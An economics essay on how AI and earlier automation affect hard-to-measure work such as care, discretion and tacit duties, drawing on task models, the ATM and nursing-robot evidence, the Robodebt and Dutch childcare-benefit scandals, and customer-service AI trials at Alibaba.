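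The economist Alex Imas sets out the steps in an essay on jobs and AI. As Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains, a worker has $h$ hours to spread over $n$ tasks, and the quality of each task is $a$ times the hours she spends on it. If she divides her time evenly, output is

$$\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{n}$$

When machines take over $k$ of the tasks at quality $\theta$, she has the same hours for fewer tasks, and output becomes

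$$\theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

Rearranging these gives the condition for output to rise:

$$\theta > \frac{ah}{n}\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{(n-k)/k}$$

The first factor on the right is the quality she used to achieve on each task. The second is always below 1, so a machine can be worse than she was and still raise output. If the machine takes one task out of two, it needs to be only half as good as she was. If it takes one out of ten, it needs to be 39% as good, and if it takes nine out of ten, 77%. She does the remaining tasks better because she has more time for each, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

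This is the clearest form of the opposing view, but it assumes she keeps working the same hours. Suppose a job has two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of a full day spent on it. The machine does one of them at quality 0.8.

| Hours kept | Quality of the first task | Quality of the human task | Output | Output per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, before automation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
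| All | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Half | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| A quarter | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the worker keeps all her hours, total output more than triples and the human task is done twice as well as before. If the firm halves her hours, the human task is done just as well as before, and any deeper cut makes it worse. With 40% of her hours, total output is still higher than before automation, so even a firm that could measure total output perfectly might not notice that the human task had gotten worse. Total output falls below its old level only when she keeps less than 31% of her hours.

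Output per hour is the same in every row after automation, so a firm that judged the change by this figure would think that keeping all the staff had worked as well as dismissing three-quarters of them.

Whether qualities multiply or add depends on the job. They plausibly multiply when a caller is being defrauded, since a quick and accurate transfer to a thief is worth nothing to the caller. Adding fits many other calls better, because a curt handler who replaces a lost card has still replaced the card. If qualities multiply, raising the quality of one task from 0.5 to 0.8 makes any improvement in the other 60% more valuable, whereas if they add, it doesn't change the value of that improvement. Autor took the multiplying view in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes at length. His examples of inputs that each play an essential role in most work include "adherence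 to rules and judicious application of discretion".

The firm also has to profit from the extra attention. If a bereaved customer gets twice as much attention but would have kept her account anyway, the bank earns no more from the handler's time, and the focus mechanism gives it no reason to keep the handler.

### Who keeps the hours

Imas argues that jobs depend largely on demand. In his example, ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm dismisses nine workers. But if lower prices bring in enough new customers, it hires more. A help desk is probably closer to the first case, because people don't lose their cards more often when replacing them becomes cheaper.

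Imas also points out that a firm gains more from automating the last task in a job than from automating one of many. If $10 million software takes over one task out of twenty, the firm still needs somebody for the other nineteen, but if it takes over the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. Firms may therefore want to automate a job that consists only of hard-to-measure work, even though nobody can easily score the result. Giving the measurable tasks to agents keeps the handler's bonus from drawing her away from the rest of her work, but it also leaves her with fewer tasks, which gives the firm more reason to automate those too.

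Firms can also cut too many hours by mistake. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating internal reviews, points out that you can't tell from a good success rate on routine cases whether the remaining cases take more work than average. Suppose that out of every 100 calls to a bank, 80 are routine and take five minutes each, while 20 are difficult and take twenty minutes each. Both groups take 400 minutes in total. If an AI agent handles the routine calls, the bank can halve its staff without affecting the difficult ones. If the bank instead cuts staff by 80% because the agent handles 80% of calls, only 160 minutes remain for the difficult ones. Each then gets eight minutes instead of twenty, even though the agent handles the routine calls perfectly.

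Not every handler who keeps her hours will use them well, either. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann model workers with different skills for different tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the others become more important, so what happens to a worker's wage depends on what else she is good at. The bank may have hired some of its handlers for speed and accuracy, and they may be no better than the agent at comforting people.

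Drawing on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, Gans argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that if software takes over the easier parts of a job, the remaining parts demand more expertise, so wages can rise while employment falls. If it takes over the most expert part, more people can do the job, and it may pay less. Neither change in wages would show whether customers were being treated better or worse.

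### Weak and strong bundles

In the models so far, a firm can remove a task from a job cheaply. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, ask what happens when it can't. In their model, a job has two tasks. AI can either assist a person who does both or do one alone while the person does the other. If the firm can separate the tasks cheaply, the job is a weak bundle, and the person's role shrinks. If separating them is expensive, the job is a strong bundle, and the person still does both tasks with AI's help.

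Travel agents show what can happen to a weak bundle. Their numbers have fallen by more than 60% since the dot-com boom, as customers learned to book flights online, according to Garicano's essay *The task is not the job* in Silicon Continent. Agents' average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano says this is because the remaining agents moved on to planning trips and finding upgrades for wealthier clients. The average might also have risen because lower-paid agents left, and it doesn't show how well former customers are managing without an agent.

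Garicano gives three reasons why a bundle may be strong. A firm may be unable to predict which tasks a customer will need. Doing one task may make a worker better at another, as when a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan more accurately. And when several people or machines contribute to one result, it may be hard to tell who is responsible for a failure. In this last case, the difficulty of measuring each contribution protects the human job, because clients and regulators want one person to answer for the result.

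His example of unpredictable demand is a customer service firm in Hangzhou, China, which his co-author Yanhui Wu visited. For two years the firm had used an AI model built for its field, but it still needed people to recognize what customers weren't saying outright and to avoid the kind of conversation that ends up on social media. A senior manager told Wu that separating this work from routine calls would mean constantly switching between AI and people, which would cost too much. This is one firm's account, but its problem was almost exactly the bank's, and it responded by keeping people on the calls.

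Radiologists are a more popular example. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk, notes that radiology is among the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels, although Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, counters that the law forbids patients from replacing a human radiologist with AI. So the number of radiologists is weak evidence that strong bundles protect jobs, and help desk workers may not have similar legal protection.

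A bundle also protects unmeasured work only if the firm knows what it would lose by splitting it up. The Hangzhou manager could see what was lost in switching between AI and people. A manager who sees only call times and repeat calls might mistake lost-card calls for a weak bundle, because splitting them up hurts callers whose problems nobody records. The firm would then split them up and think it had saved money.

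*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) examines when a firm splits a job after automating part of it. If the firm divides the tasks between workers, the second worker has to reconstruct what the first one did. This is easy when the machine has a standard interface, so the job tends to split, but when operating the machine requires knowledge of the case, the job tends to widen. An AI agent that sends a handler a neat summary of each call would therefore encourage the bank to split the work. But the summary helps only if it includes what matters, and it will leave out the fear in Mr Harris's voice if the agent didn't detect it.

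### Duties that workers do in passing

Workers perform some unmeasured duties during measured tasks, not in separate time. For example, a call handler may come to suspect that a relative has been taking a caller's money while she is replacing the caller's card. If an AI agent replaces the card instead, she loses that chance to notice. Giving her an extra hour in the afternoon doesn't restore it, because the caller has already gone.

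The bank could ask a person to handle just that part of the call, but that can take more staff time than leaving the whole call to the agent. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a firm may give AI a step that people do better, because AI already does the steps before and after it. A person then checks only the final result of the chain. Suppose a lost-card call involves verifying the caller's identity, asking what happened and issuing a new card. A handler needs three minutes to ask what happened and two minutes to check any piece of the agent's work. If she does the middle step herself, she also has to check the agent's work before and after it, for a total of seven minutes. If the agent does all three steps, she checks only the end result, which takes four minutes on average even if half of the attempts fail and the agent has to start again.

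The saving depends on the final check catching earlier failures. A card in the right name, sent to the right address, passes the check even if the agent never asked about the relative. The bank's comparison counts only the failures that show up in the card. The evidence for the model doesn't settle how often the check misses a failure, because it concerns which steps AI does rather than how well it does them.

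Routine work can also teach people skills they need for other tasks. *Workflows and Automation* models jobs in which doing one task makes a worker more productive at related ones. Workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice helps them with the tasks it can't. Automating the first few tasks in such a group may barely raise output, while automating the rest raises it more. A handler who takes a few lost-card calls each day might therefore be better with frightened callers than one who takes none. The bank will keep those calls for her only if it knows they are useful practice, and a record of cost per call will make them look like waste.

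### Care that nobody pays for

Handlers may also give callers time that the bank never asked for. In the theory of the single worker, people willingly do some work without a bonus. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models workers who enjoy some of their tasks and spend unpaid time on them. In the model, a firm can set a price for the whole job, or pay for a minimum number of hours on each task and let workers add more.

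The second kind of contract has a drawback for the firm, because a minimum doesn't stop a worker from doing too much of a task she likes. Suppose the bank pays a handler for six hours of routine calls and one hour of calling bereaved customers back, and she spends a second, unpaid hour on those calls. The bank may be delighted, or it may want her to stop, for instance if it worries about what she promises them. Gans shows that a firm in this position has another reason to automate the task she enjoys, which is to limit how much of it gets done. The bank might automate the calls to bereaved customers because its staff spend too much time on them, even if the agent is no cheaper. In the model, a salary for the whole bundle of tasks removes the problem.

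Payroll records can't show what happens to the unpaid hour. The bank paid the employee for seven hours before automation, and it might pay her for seven hours of checking the agent's work afterwards. The wage bill would be the same, but the bereaved customers would lose two hours of her attention, one of which was never recorded. Or, if she no longer has to write up her calls, she may spend the time she saves on the customers she likes to help, and payroll won't record that either.

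The tasks workers enjoy aren't always the ones customers need. In his essay, Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to get through documentation and support tickets faster, then spends the time refining a favorite tool. The people who filed the tickets want help, so they may be worse off. Workers' preferences also affect how much the rest of the job costs. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) examines firms that don't know which tasks their workers like. When firms know very little about these preferences, automating one task can make it more expensive to get the others done.

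Managers seem to care whether people enjoy their work, at least in experiments. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people to imagine they were managers assigning projects to a person or an AI system. The participants saw how accurate each was likely to be and how much the person would enjoy the task. In the first experiment, about 35 points of enjoyment made up for 10 points of accuracy. In the second, it took about 30 points when the stakes were low and 61 when they were high.

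The participants made hypothetical choices and had no budget to protect, so real managers may be less generous. The experiment also gave them figures for both accuracy and enjoyment. A manager deciding who should speak to the bereaved is likely to have a figure for the agent's accuracy but none for how much the work means to the handler. Collins and colleagues also gave these choices to 21 language models. When the stakes were high, 11 of the models put so much weight on accuracy that enjoyment hardly counted, which could matter if firms use AI to allocate work.

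### When AI makes the counted work pay better

In the cases so far, an AI agent takes over the measured tasks. Many firms instead give their staff AI tools and leave both kinds of task in the same job. Suppose a tool lets the call handler close twice as many calls for the same effort, and the bank keeps the best bonus from the two-task example, 0.5 per call. Each unit of effort on closing calls now earns her 1 instead of 0.5. This affects her choices in the same way as doubling the bonus, so her effort on noticing falls from 0.33 to zero. If an AI agent had taken over the calls completely, that effort would have risen to 1.

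The bank could prevent this by halving the bonus per call when it introduces the tool. But it may not want to, because closing calls has become more productive. In the example, the bank gains from halving the bonus only if a unit of noticing is worth more than two and a half closed calls. So the decline could be a deliberate trade-off rather than neglect.

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a similar problem among people competing for jobs or prizes. Each contestant's average performance is

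$$\mu = \nu(a,\theta) + \xi(b;\gamma)$$

where $a$ is creative effort, $\theta$ is the contestant's own expertise, $b$ is routine effort and $\gamma$ is how capable AI is. The employer wants creative effort but sees only the total. Better AI raises the return to routine effort, and when it is good enough, contestants stop making creative effort altogether. Strong and weak contestants then perform alike, so the employer can no longer tell them apart.

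The evidence for this model comes from nearly 1,500 code submissions to machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Stronger contestants used more creative techniques than weaker ones but about the same number of routine techniques, which supports the distinction between the two kinds of effort. But the competitions took place before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether AI leads people to drop creative effort.

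Qiu and colleagues recommend larger rewards for top performers and evaluations that depend more on creative work. Larger rewards seem to contradict the advice of Holmstrom and Milgrom, who would weaken a bonus when it draws effort away from something valuable, but the two approaches suit different kinds of work. In a contest, creative effort raises the score, so a steeper reward can encourage more of it. Noticing how callers are doesn't raise the handler's count of closed calls, and a bigger prize for the highest count would give her even less reason to stay on the line with the widow.

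## What did earlier automation do to care, discretion and tacit duties?

Cash machines took over the most easily counted part of a bank teller's job long before any bank had an AI agent. Since then, other machines and software have taken over parts of the work of clerks, nursing homes and public benefits offices. Most were far simpler than AI agents, but people have used them long enough to see some of what happened to the work they didn't automate.

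### Bank tellers

The number of cash machines in the US grew from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002. Over the same period, the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), which uses data collected by the economist James Bessen. The Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes Bessen's estimate that the average urban branch went from about 21 tellers to 13. Needing fewer tellers made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Total US employment grew by about a quarter in those years, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

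Bessen (2015), in *Tellers, toil and technology*, argues that technology like the ATM moves workers into new jobs rather than replacing them entirely. The tellers' new job was partly selling. They handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers who might want a loan, especially small businesses. This seems to support the opposing view, since a machine took over the countable task and tellers had more time for conversation.

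But sales are easy to count too. In 2016 US regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo because branch staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorized. The scandal is a reminder that a firm can move freed time from one measured task to another, though cash machines didn't cause it. We also can't tell from Bessen's figures what happened to tellers' tacit duties, such as asking an elderly customer why he is withdrawing so much money.

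The US had 18% more bank branches in 2017 than in 2000, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*, but the number has since fallen. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, attributes this largely to customers being able to deposit cheques and send money by phone, and cites a 15% fall in teller jobs between 2022 and 2023. The two technologies had opposite effects on tellers because cash machines made branches cheaper to run, while phones gave customers less reason to visit them.

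In *Are Credit Markets Still Local?* (2019), the economist Hoai-Luu Nguyen estimated how much small-business lending a neighbourhood loses when a bank branch closes. She studied closures that followed bank mergers, because these are less likely than other closures to reflect a local slump. New lending to small businesses nearby fell by about $453,000 a year, from a baseline of $4.7 million, and stayed low for up to six years. Other banks could see the same accounts and credit scores, so a plausible explanation is that the closures lost what branch staff knew about local borrowers but had never written down. Automation didn't cause these closures, but closures caused by phone banking could destroy the same kind of knowledge.

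### Clerks and social skills

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost many of their tasks to computers after 1980, with opposite results. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their numbers grew by 175%.

Autor and Thompson's explanation in *Expertise* (2025), which Gans also uses, depends on whether computers took the simpler tasks or the more expert ones. The paper measures how expert a task is by the words in its official description, since specialized work tends to need rarer words. By this measure, accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks and inventory clerks lost their harder ones, and both results fit the explanation.

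An accounting clerk who spends her day on disputed bills probably uses more discretion than one who used to type in figures, while an inventory clerk who scans boxes while software decides what to order probably uses less than his predecessor did. These are guesses, because the study covers pay, employment and expertise rather than how people did their work. Still, the inventory example counts against the idea that automating routine tasks always leaves people with the parts that need judgement.

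Evidence on social skills gives more support to the opposing view. The economist David Deming found in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) that jobs that required a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US workforce between 1980 and 2012. Jobs that required mathematics but little social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. He also compared two groups of young Americans, surveyed about twenty years apart, and found that social skills raised pay more in the later group.

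Employers pay for social skills even though they have no reliable score for them, so they evidently don't ignore everything they can't score. But Deming explains this by teamwork. In his model, people who get on well with colleagues can divide up work more easily, so each person does what they are best at and the employer gets more output. An employer could pay well for that and still give its staff no time to help a widow.

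### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japanese nursing homes are a more direct test because they sell care. They have bought robots that lift residents, help them walk or monitor them in bed, often because they can't find enough staff. The robots take over some physical work and night-time checks. Nobody scores a care worker's patience or conversation, but homes record some results of good and bad care.

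Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed nursing homes in 2020 and 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. Homes that adopted robots had 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer falls at night, according to ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024). Pressure ulcers are sores that develop when nobody turns a bedridden resident often enough, so they are a fairly good sign of neglect. According to the paper's abstract, homes with robots also restrained residents less, and their care workers shifted effort towards "human touch" tasks. However, robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls.

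During months of fieldwork in a Japanese nursing home, the anthropologist James Wright found that robots made more work for staff overall, and that some of this work replaced time with residents (*Robots Won't Save Japan*, 2023). Staff gave up on a lifting robot within days because wheeling it from room to room took time they would otherwise have spent with residents. A humanoid robot called Pepper led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents would join in. Staff also had to watch a robotic seal after one resident tried to remove its fur and another became so attached to it that she wouldn't eat or go to bed without it.

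Both accounts can be right, partly because they concern different machines. In the surveys, the link between robots and staffing was strongest for monitoring robots, which can save a care worker a round of checks and don't have to be moved around. The survey results are also averages over many homes, and the home Wright studied may have been worse than average.

Staffing may explain more of the difference. *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan's Aging Society*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes an earlier study by the same researchers, in which homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff than homes without. All of the extra staff were non-regular employees, such as part-timers. Suppose a home has 20 care workers on eight-hour shifts, and its robots save four hours of work a day but need six hours of tending. Residents lose two hours of attention a day. If the home also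 hires one more care worker, a 5% increase, residents gain six hours a day overall, even though the robots still take more time than they save.

So the extra staff may explain some of the improvement attributed to the robots. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, which uses surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese homes, found fewer pressure ulcers in homes with more staff per resident, but no link between staffing and the use of restraints. The fall in restraints is therefore better evidence that the robots helped, perhaps because staff are less inclined to restrain a resident if a sensor will alert them when he gets up.

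Well-run homes may also be more likely to buy robots, and the earlier study found signs of better management in the homes that had them. In their latest paper, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) find that robots make it easier to keep staff, but they say only that robots "may not be detrimental" to the quality of care, which is a much weaker claim than a 26% fall in pressure ulcers would suggest.

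### From the front desk to the system designer

In public administration, the main worry has been discretion. In the late twentieth century, the political scientist Michael Lipsky coined the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, benefit officials and others who apply general rules to particular people. A benefit official, for example, can wait an extra week for a missing form from an applicant who has just left hospital, or treat another applicant worse because of her accent.

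In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers were changing such jobs. First, officials became screen-level bureaucrats, entering details into a program that guided their decisions. Then, in some agencies, the computer began making the decisions itself. Their examples were Dutch student grants and traffic fines, where the remaining staff mostly designed the system, managed it or answered questions from the public.

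In their account, discretion moved to the people who turned the law into software, since a law seldom defines every term a program needs. For example, somebody has to decide what counts as living with one's parents. An official might have decided this for one student at a time, with the student in front of her, but a designer decides it once for everybody. This can make decisions more equal and less open to prejudice. But a designer's mistake is repeated in every case it applies to, and the designer may never meet any of the people affected.

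### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme had this weakness. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and automated the recovery of overpaid social security benefits, using simple division rather than AI. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023.

People on Australian benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office had figures from employers, usually for the whole year. The Department of Human Services had compared these figures with people's reported earnings for years before Robodebt. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains that staff used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the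 file and contacted the person. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer asked the employer for more detailed pay records.

Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue about 867,000 discrepancies from just three financial years. It sent people a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or if they simply confirmed the employer's figure, the computer assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight:

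$$\bar{y} = \frac{Y}{n}$$

Here $Y$ is the pay the employer reported and $n$ is the number of fortnights it covered, often all 26 in the year. If the average $\bar{y}$ was more than someone could earn before their benefit was cut, the computer treated the excess as income they had hidden.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the robodebt computer averages to A$500 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$300 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid A$100 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$1,300 in total. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, making the bill A$1,430, although she owes nothing. The benefit rates here are invented, but the problem was common. The Conversation's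 *Why robodebt's use of 'income averaging' lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging is especially unreliable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

A compliance officer could have cleared this up with one phone call. But the expected savings depended on keeping officers out of the process, and the department deliberately left their phone number off the letters. It told officers to send callers back to the website. People had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, though some of their employers had gone out of business and the department's own site had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

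In a 2015 pilot, only about 40% of people made contact. The department should therefore have expected most people to get a debt based on averaging, often because the letter had gone to an old address. In September 2016 it went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, so in one week it wrote to as many people as officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

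The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the court judgment that approved the latest compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food or died by suicide as a result of the scheme. About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total. The government had expected the package of measures that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

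Robodebt didn't save much labor. Its online system worked so badly that the department running it had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### The warnings

People warned the government about Robodebt from the beginning. In 2014 the department's own analysis showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff had calculated by hand. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who objected that nobody had tested the proposal.

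In February 2015 officials told the minister that the scheme would need a change in the law. The version that went to Cabinet a few weeks later didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the department would assess income the same way as before. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the policy department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared.

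By the end of 2016 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, and there was a report of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister explaining why averaging gave wrong answers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, investigated. But a second official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the law. Tribunals hearing individual appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the department kept using it until November 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General had advised that it didn't comply with the law.

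*More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes submissions from front-line staff who said that they and their bosses had known the debt collection was illegal. These anonymous accounts came years later, so they may benefit from hindsight. But Macdonald also reports that public servants felt silenced when they raised concerns and that some left.

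Robodebt is therefore an awkward example of automation neglecting what is hard to measure. The fear and shame it caused were hard to measure, but the accuracy of the debts wasn't, and the department had measured it. In 2021 the judge who approved the first settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder likelier than a conspiracy (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021). The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the earlier case had lacked. Whatever the scheme had been at first, it was no longer an oversight after early 2017, and Justice Beach considered its continuation from then on "clearly disreputable".

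### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as if they had cheated on childcare benefits. It could demand a whole year's benefit back, often more than €10,000, because of a missing signature or an unpaid part of a childcare bill. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes an algorithm, introduced in 2013, that chose applications for closer checks and gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Unlike Robodebt, this system passed cases to an official. But the official received no explanation of why the algorithm had chosen a case, and until October 2019 the authorities and the highest administrative court read the law as requiring full repayment even for small mistakes. An official who thought this absurd could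 do little about it. Keeping people in the process therefore doesn't preserve discretion if they aren't allowed to use it.

### Who kept the time, and who could complain

| | Staff and their time | Who bore the harm | Could they leave or complain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash machines, to 2002 | Fewer tellers per branch, slightly more overall | Any customer whose problem a teller would have noticed | They could ask for a teller or change banks |
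| Nursing-home robots | Slightly more staff in homes with robots | Residents and care workers | Leaving is hard, but homes record falls and ulcers |
| Robodebt | Averaging replaced most checks by officers | People on benefits, then taxpayers | They could appeal, but the rule stayed the same |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials stayed but had little discretion | Parents | Courts upheld the demands until 2019 |

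Outcomes were better where organizations kept staff and left them free to use their time well and to stop using a machine if they chose. The care workers in Wright's study abandoned the lifting robot within days, so it did little harm to residents. Robodebt's compliance officers could see that people were struggling with the website but had instructions to send them back to it.

Who paid for mistakes also mattered. A bank that irritates its customers loses business fairly soon, but for years Robodebt's mistakes looked like income to the government, because each wrong debt that somebody paid added to the savings. The government bore the cost only after a court case. Some claimants may not receive their compensation until July 2028, more than eight years after the government stopped using averaging.

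We can't tell from these cases which factor mattered most, because the two scandals differ from the other cases in nearly every way. The sample is also uneven, because some harms are easier to notice than others. Robodebt had a Royal Commission because hundreds of thousands of people got a letter demanding money. No one is notified when a cash machine allows a fraud that a teller would have stopped, so some of the apparently good outcomes may include losses that no one has found.

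Being able to leave also helps only people who know something has gone wrong. The bank's customers can switch to a competitor, but the man who has just sent his savings to a thief has no reason to switch yet. Records may partly make up for this. In nursing homes, a record of pressure ulcers can reveal poor care even if the resident can't speak.

Complaints need to reach somebody who can change the system. Under Robodebt, a person could win an appeal against averaging and have the debt cancelled, while the computer kept issuing other debts calculated the same way. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency consult front-line staff when it designs new programs and tell its senior officials about important tribunal rulings.

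## What have AI deployments shown so far?

A language model can chat with a customer or write up a doctor's appointment, whereas the computer behind Robodebt could only do arithmetic. Some organizations have given a language model to part of their staff before the rest, so researchers could compare the two groups. The best evidence from these comparisons comes from customer service and clinics, where patience and attention matter a great deal but employers measure them badly.

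### Helping customer service staff

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers, some of whom got access to an AI assistant at different times. During text chats, the assistant suggested replies that workers could use or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled workers gained the most, in both speed and quality.

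Customers became happier, which suggests that the extra speed did not come from being less patient with them. Their messages grew more positive by about half a standard deviation, according to software that rates the tone of text. The share of chats in which customers asked for a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6%.

The assistant's designers made it favour empathetic replies and trained it partly on chats by the best workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it passed on good habits those workers had never put into words. Workers who followed its suggestions closely stayed faster even when it was down, so they had apparently learned from it. This is good evidence for the opposing view, because software trained on recorded work captured some tacit knowledge and spread it. However, the best and most experienced workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their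 work fell slightly.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested a similar assistant on its shopping site Taobao and chose at random which workers got it. At the start of a chat, the assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that chats got shorter and customers gave higher ratings. But customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before, so the assistant seems to have improved the conversation more than the solution.

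The fifth of workers with the best ratings before the experiment did worse with the assistant, which a firm that looked only at the average would have missed. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back for more help. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that had served customers well. Taobao's workers handle several chats at once, and when the best workers used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. Too much trust in the software is an unlikely reason, since these workers followed its suggestions less than others did.

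A telemarketing experiment came closer to a real division of labour. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), a company randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales workers, who worked either with or without an AI chatbot. The chatbot did the routine part and filtered out people who weren't interested. Less skilled workers then took longer over their tasks, because the remaining customers were harder to deal with. Nan Jia and colleagues, who ran the experiment, found that workers with the chatbot answered customers' questions more creatively and sold more. These gains went mostly to the more skilled workers, so automating the routine work seems to help with the rest of the job mainly when the worker is already good at it.

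### When an AI agent takes the chat

In each of these experiments, a person dealt with the customer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which an AI agent could handle the whole conversation. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 Taobao workers to supervise the agent and 345 to continue working without it. The agent took standard requests, which made up about 6% of chats. Its supervisor could step in at any time, and monitoring software handed over a chat if the agent was stuck or the customer seemed upset. The supervisors handled all their other chats themselves.

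Standard chats became about 15% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The other chats, which the AI agent did not work on, became about 2% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. Customers were less satisfied where the agent did the work, roughly as one side of the argument would predict, and more satisfied where it had freed up a person, as the other side would.

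The agent took so few chats that the gain slightly outweighed the loss:

$$0.94 \times 0.09 - 0.06 \times 0.41 \approx 0.06$$

Wang and colleagues measured almost the same change across all chats, though it was small enough to be due to chance. If both effects stayed the same size as the agent took on more work, the average rating would start to fall once the agent handled more than about 18% of chats. Both effects would probably change, however, because more automation would free more time but also give the agent less familiar requests.

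The supervisors seem to have given some of their freed attention to the chats that needed a person. They switched away from those chats less often and spent about six fewer seconds away from each one, out of an average of three and a half minutes. This small change may not explain the whole rise in ratings.

Alibaba paid workers by the chat and added a quality bonus only for chats the agent couldn't take. Supervisors who could leave standard requests to the agent therefore also had a financial reason to put any spare effort into the other chats. A worker in the two-task model would respond to a score in the same way, and here the score happened to reward good service. It's less clear that supervisors would have spent the time on work that nobody paid for.

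To find where the ratings had fallen, the researchers compared the agent's chats with similar chats that people handled alone. They report changes in duration as log differences, which convert to the following percentages.

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Rating | Customer came back within a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent finished it alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |
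| Software saw that the agent was stuck | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software saw that the customer was upset | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| The supervisor stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points, possibly chance |

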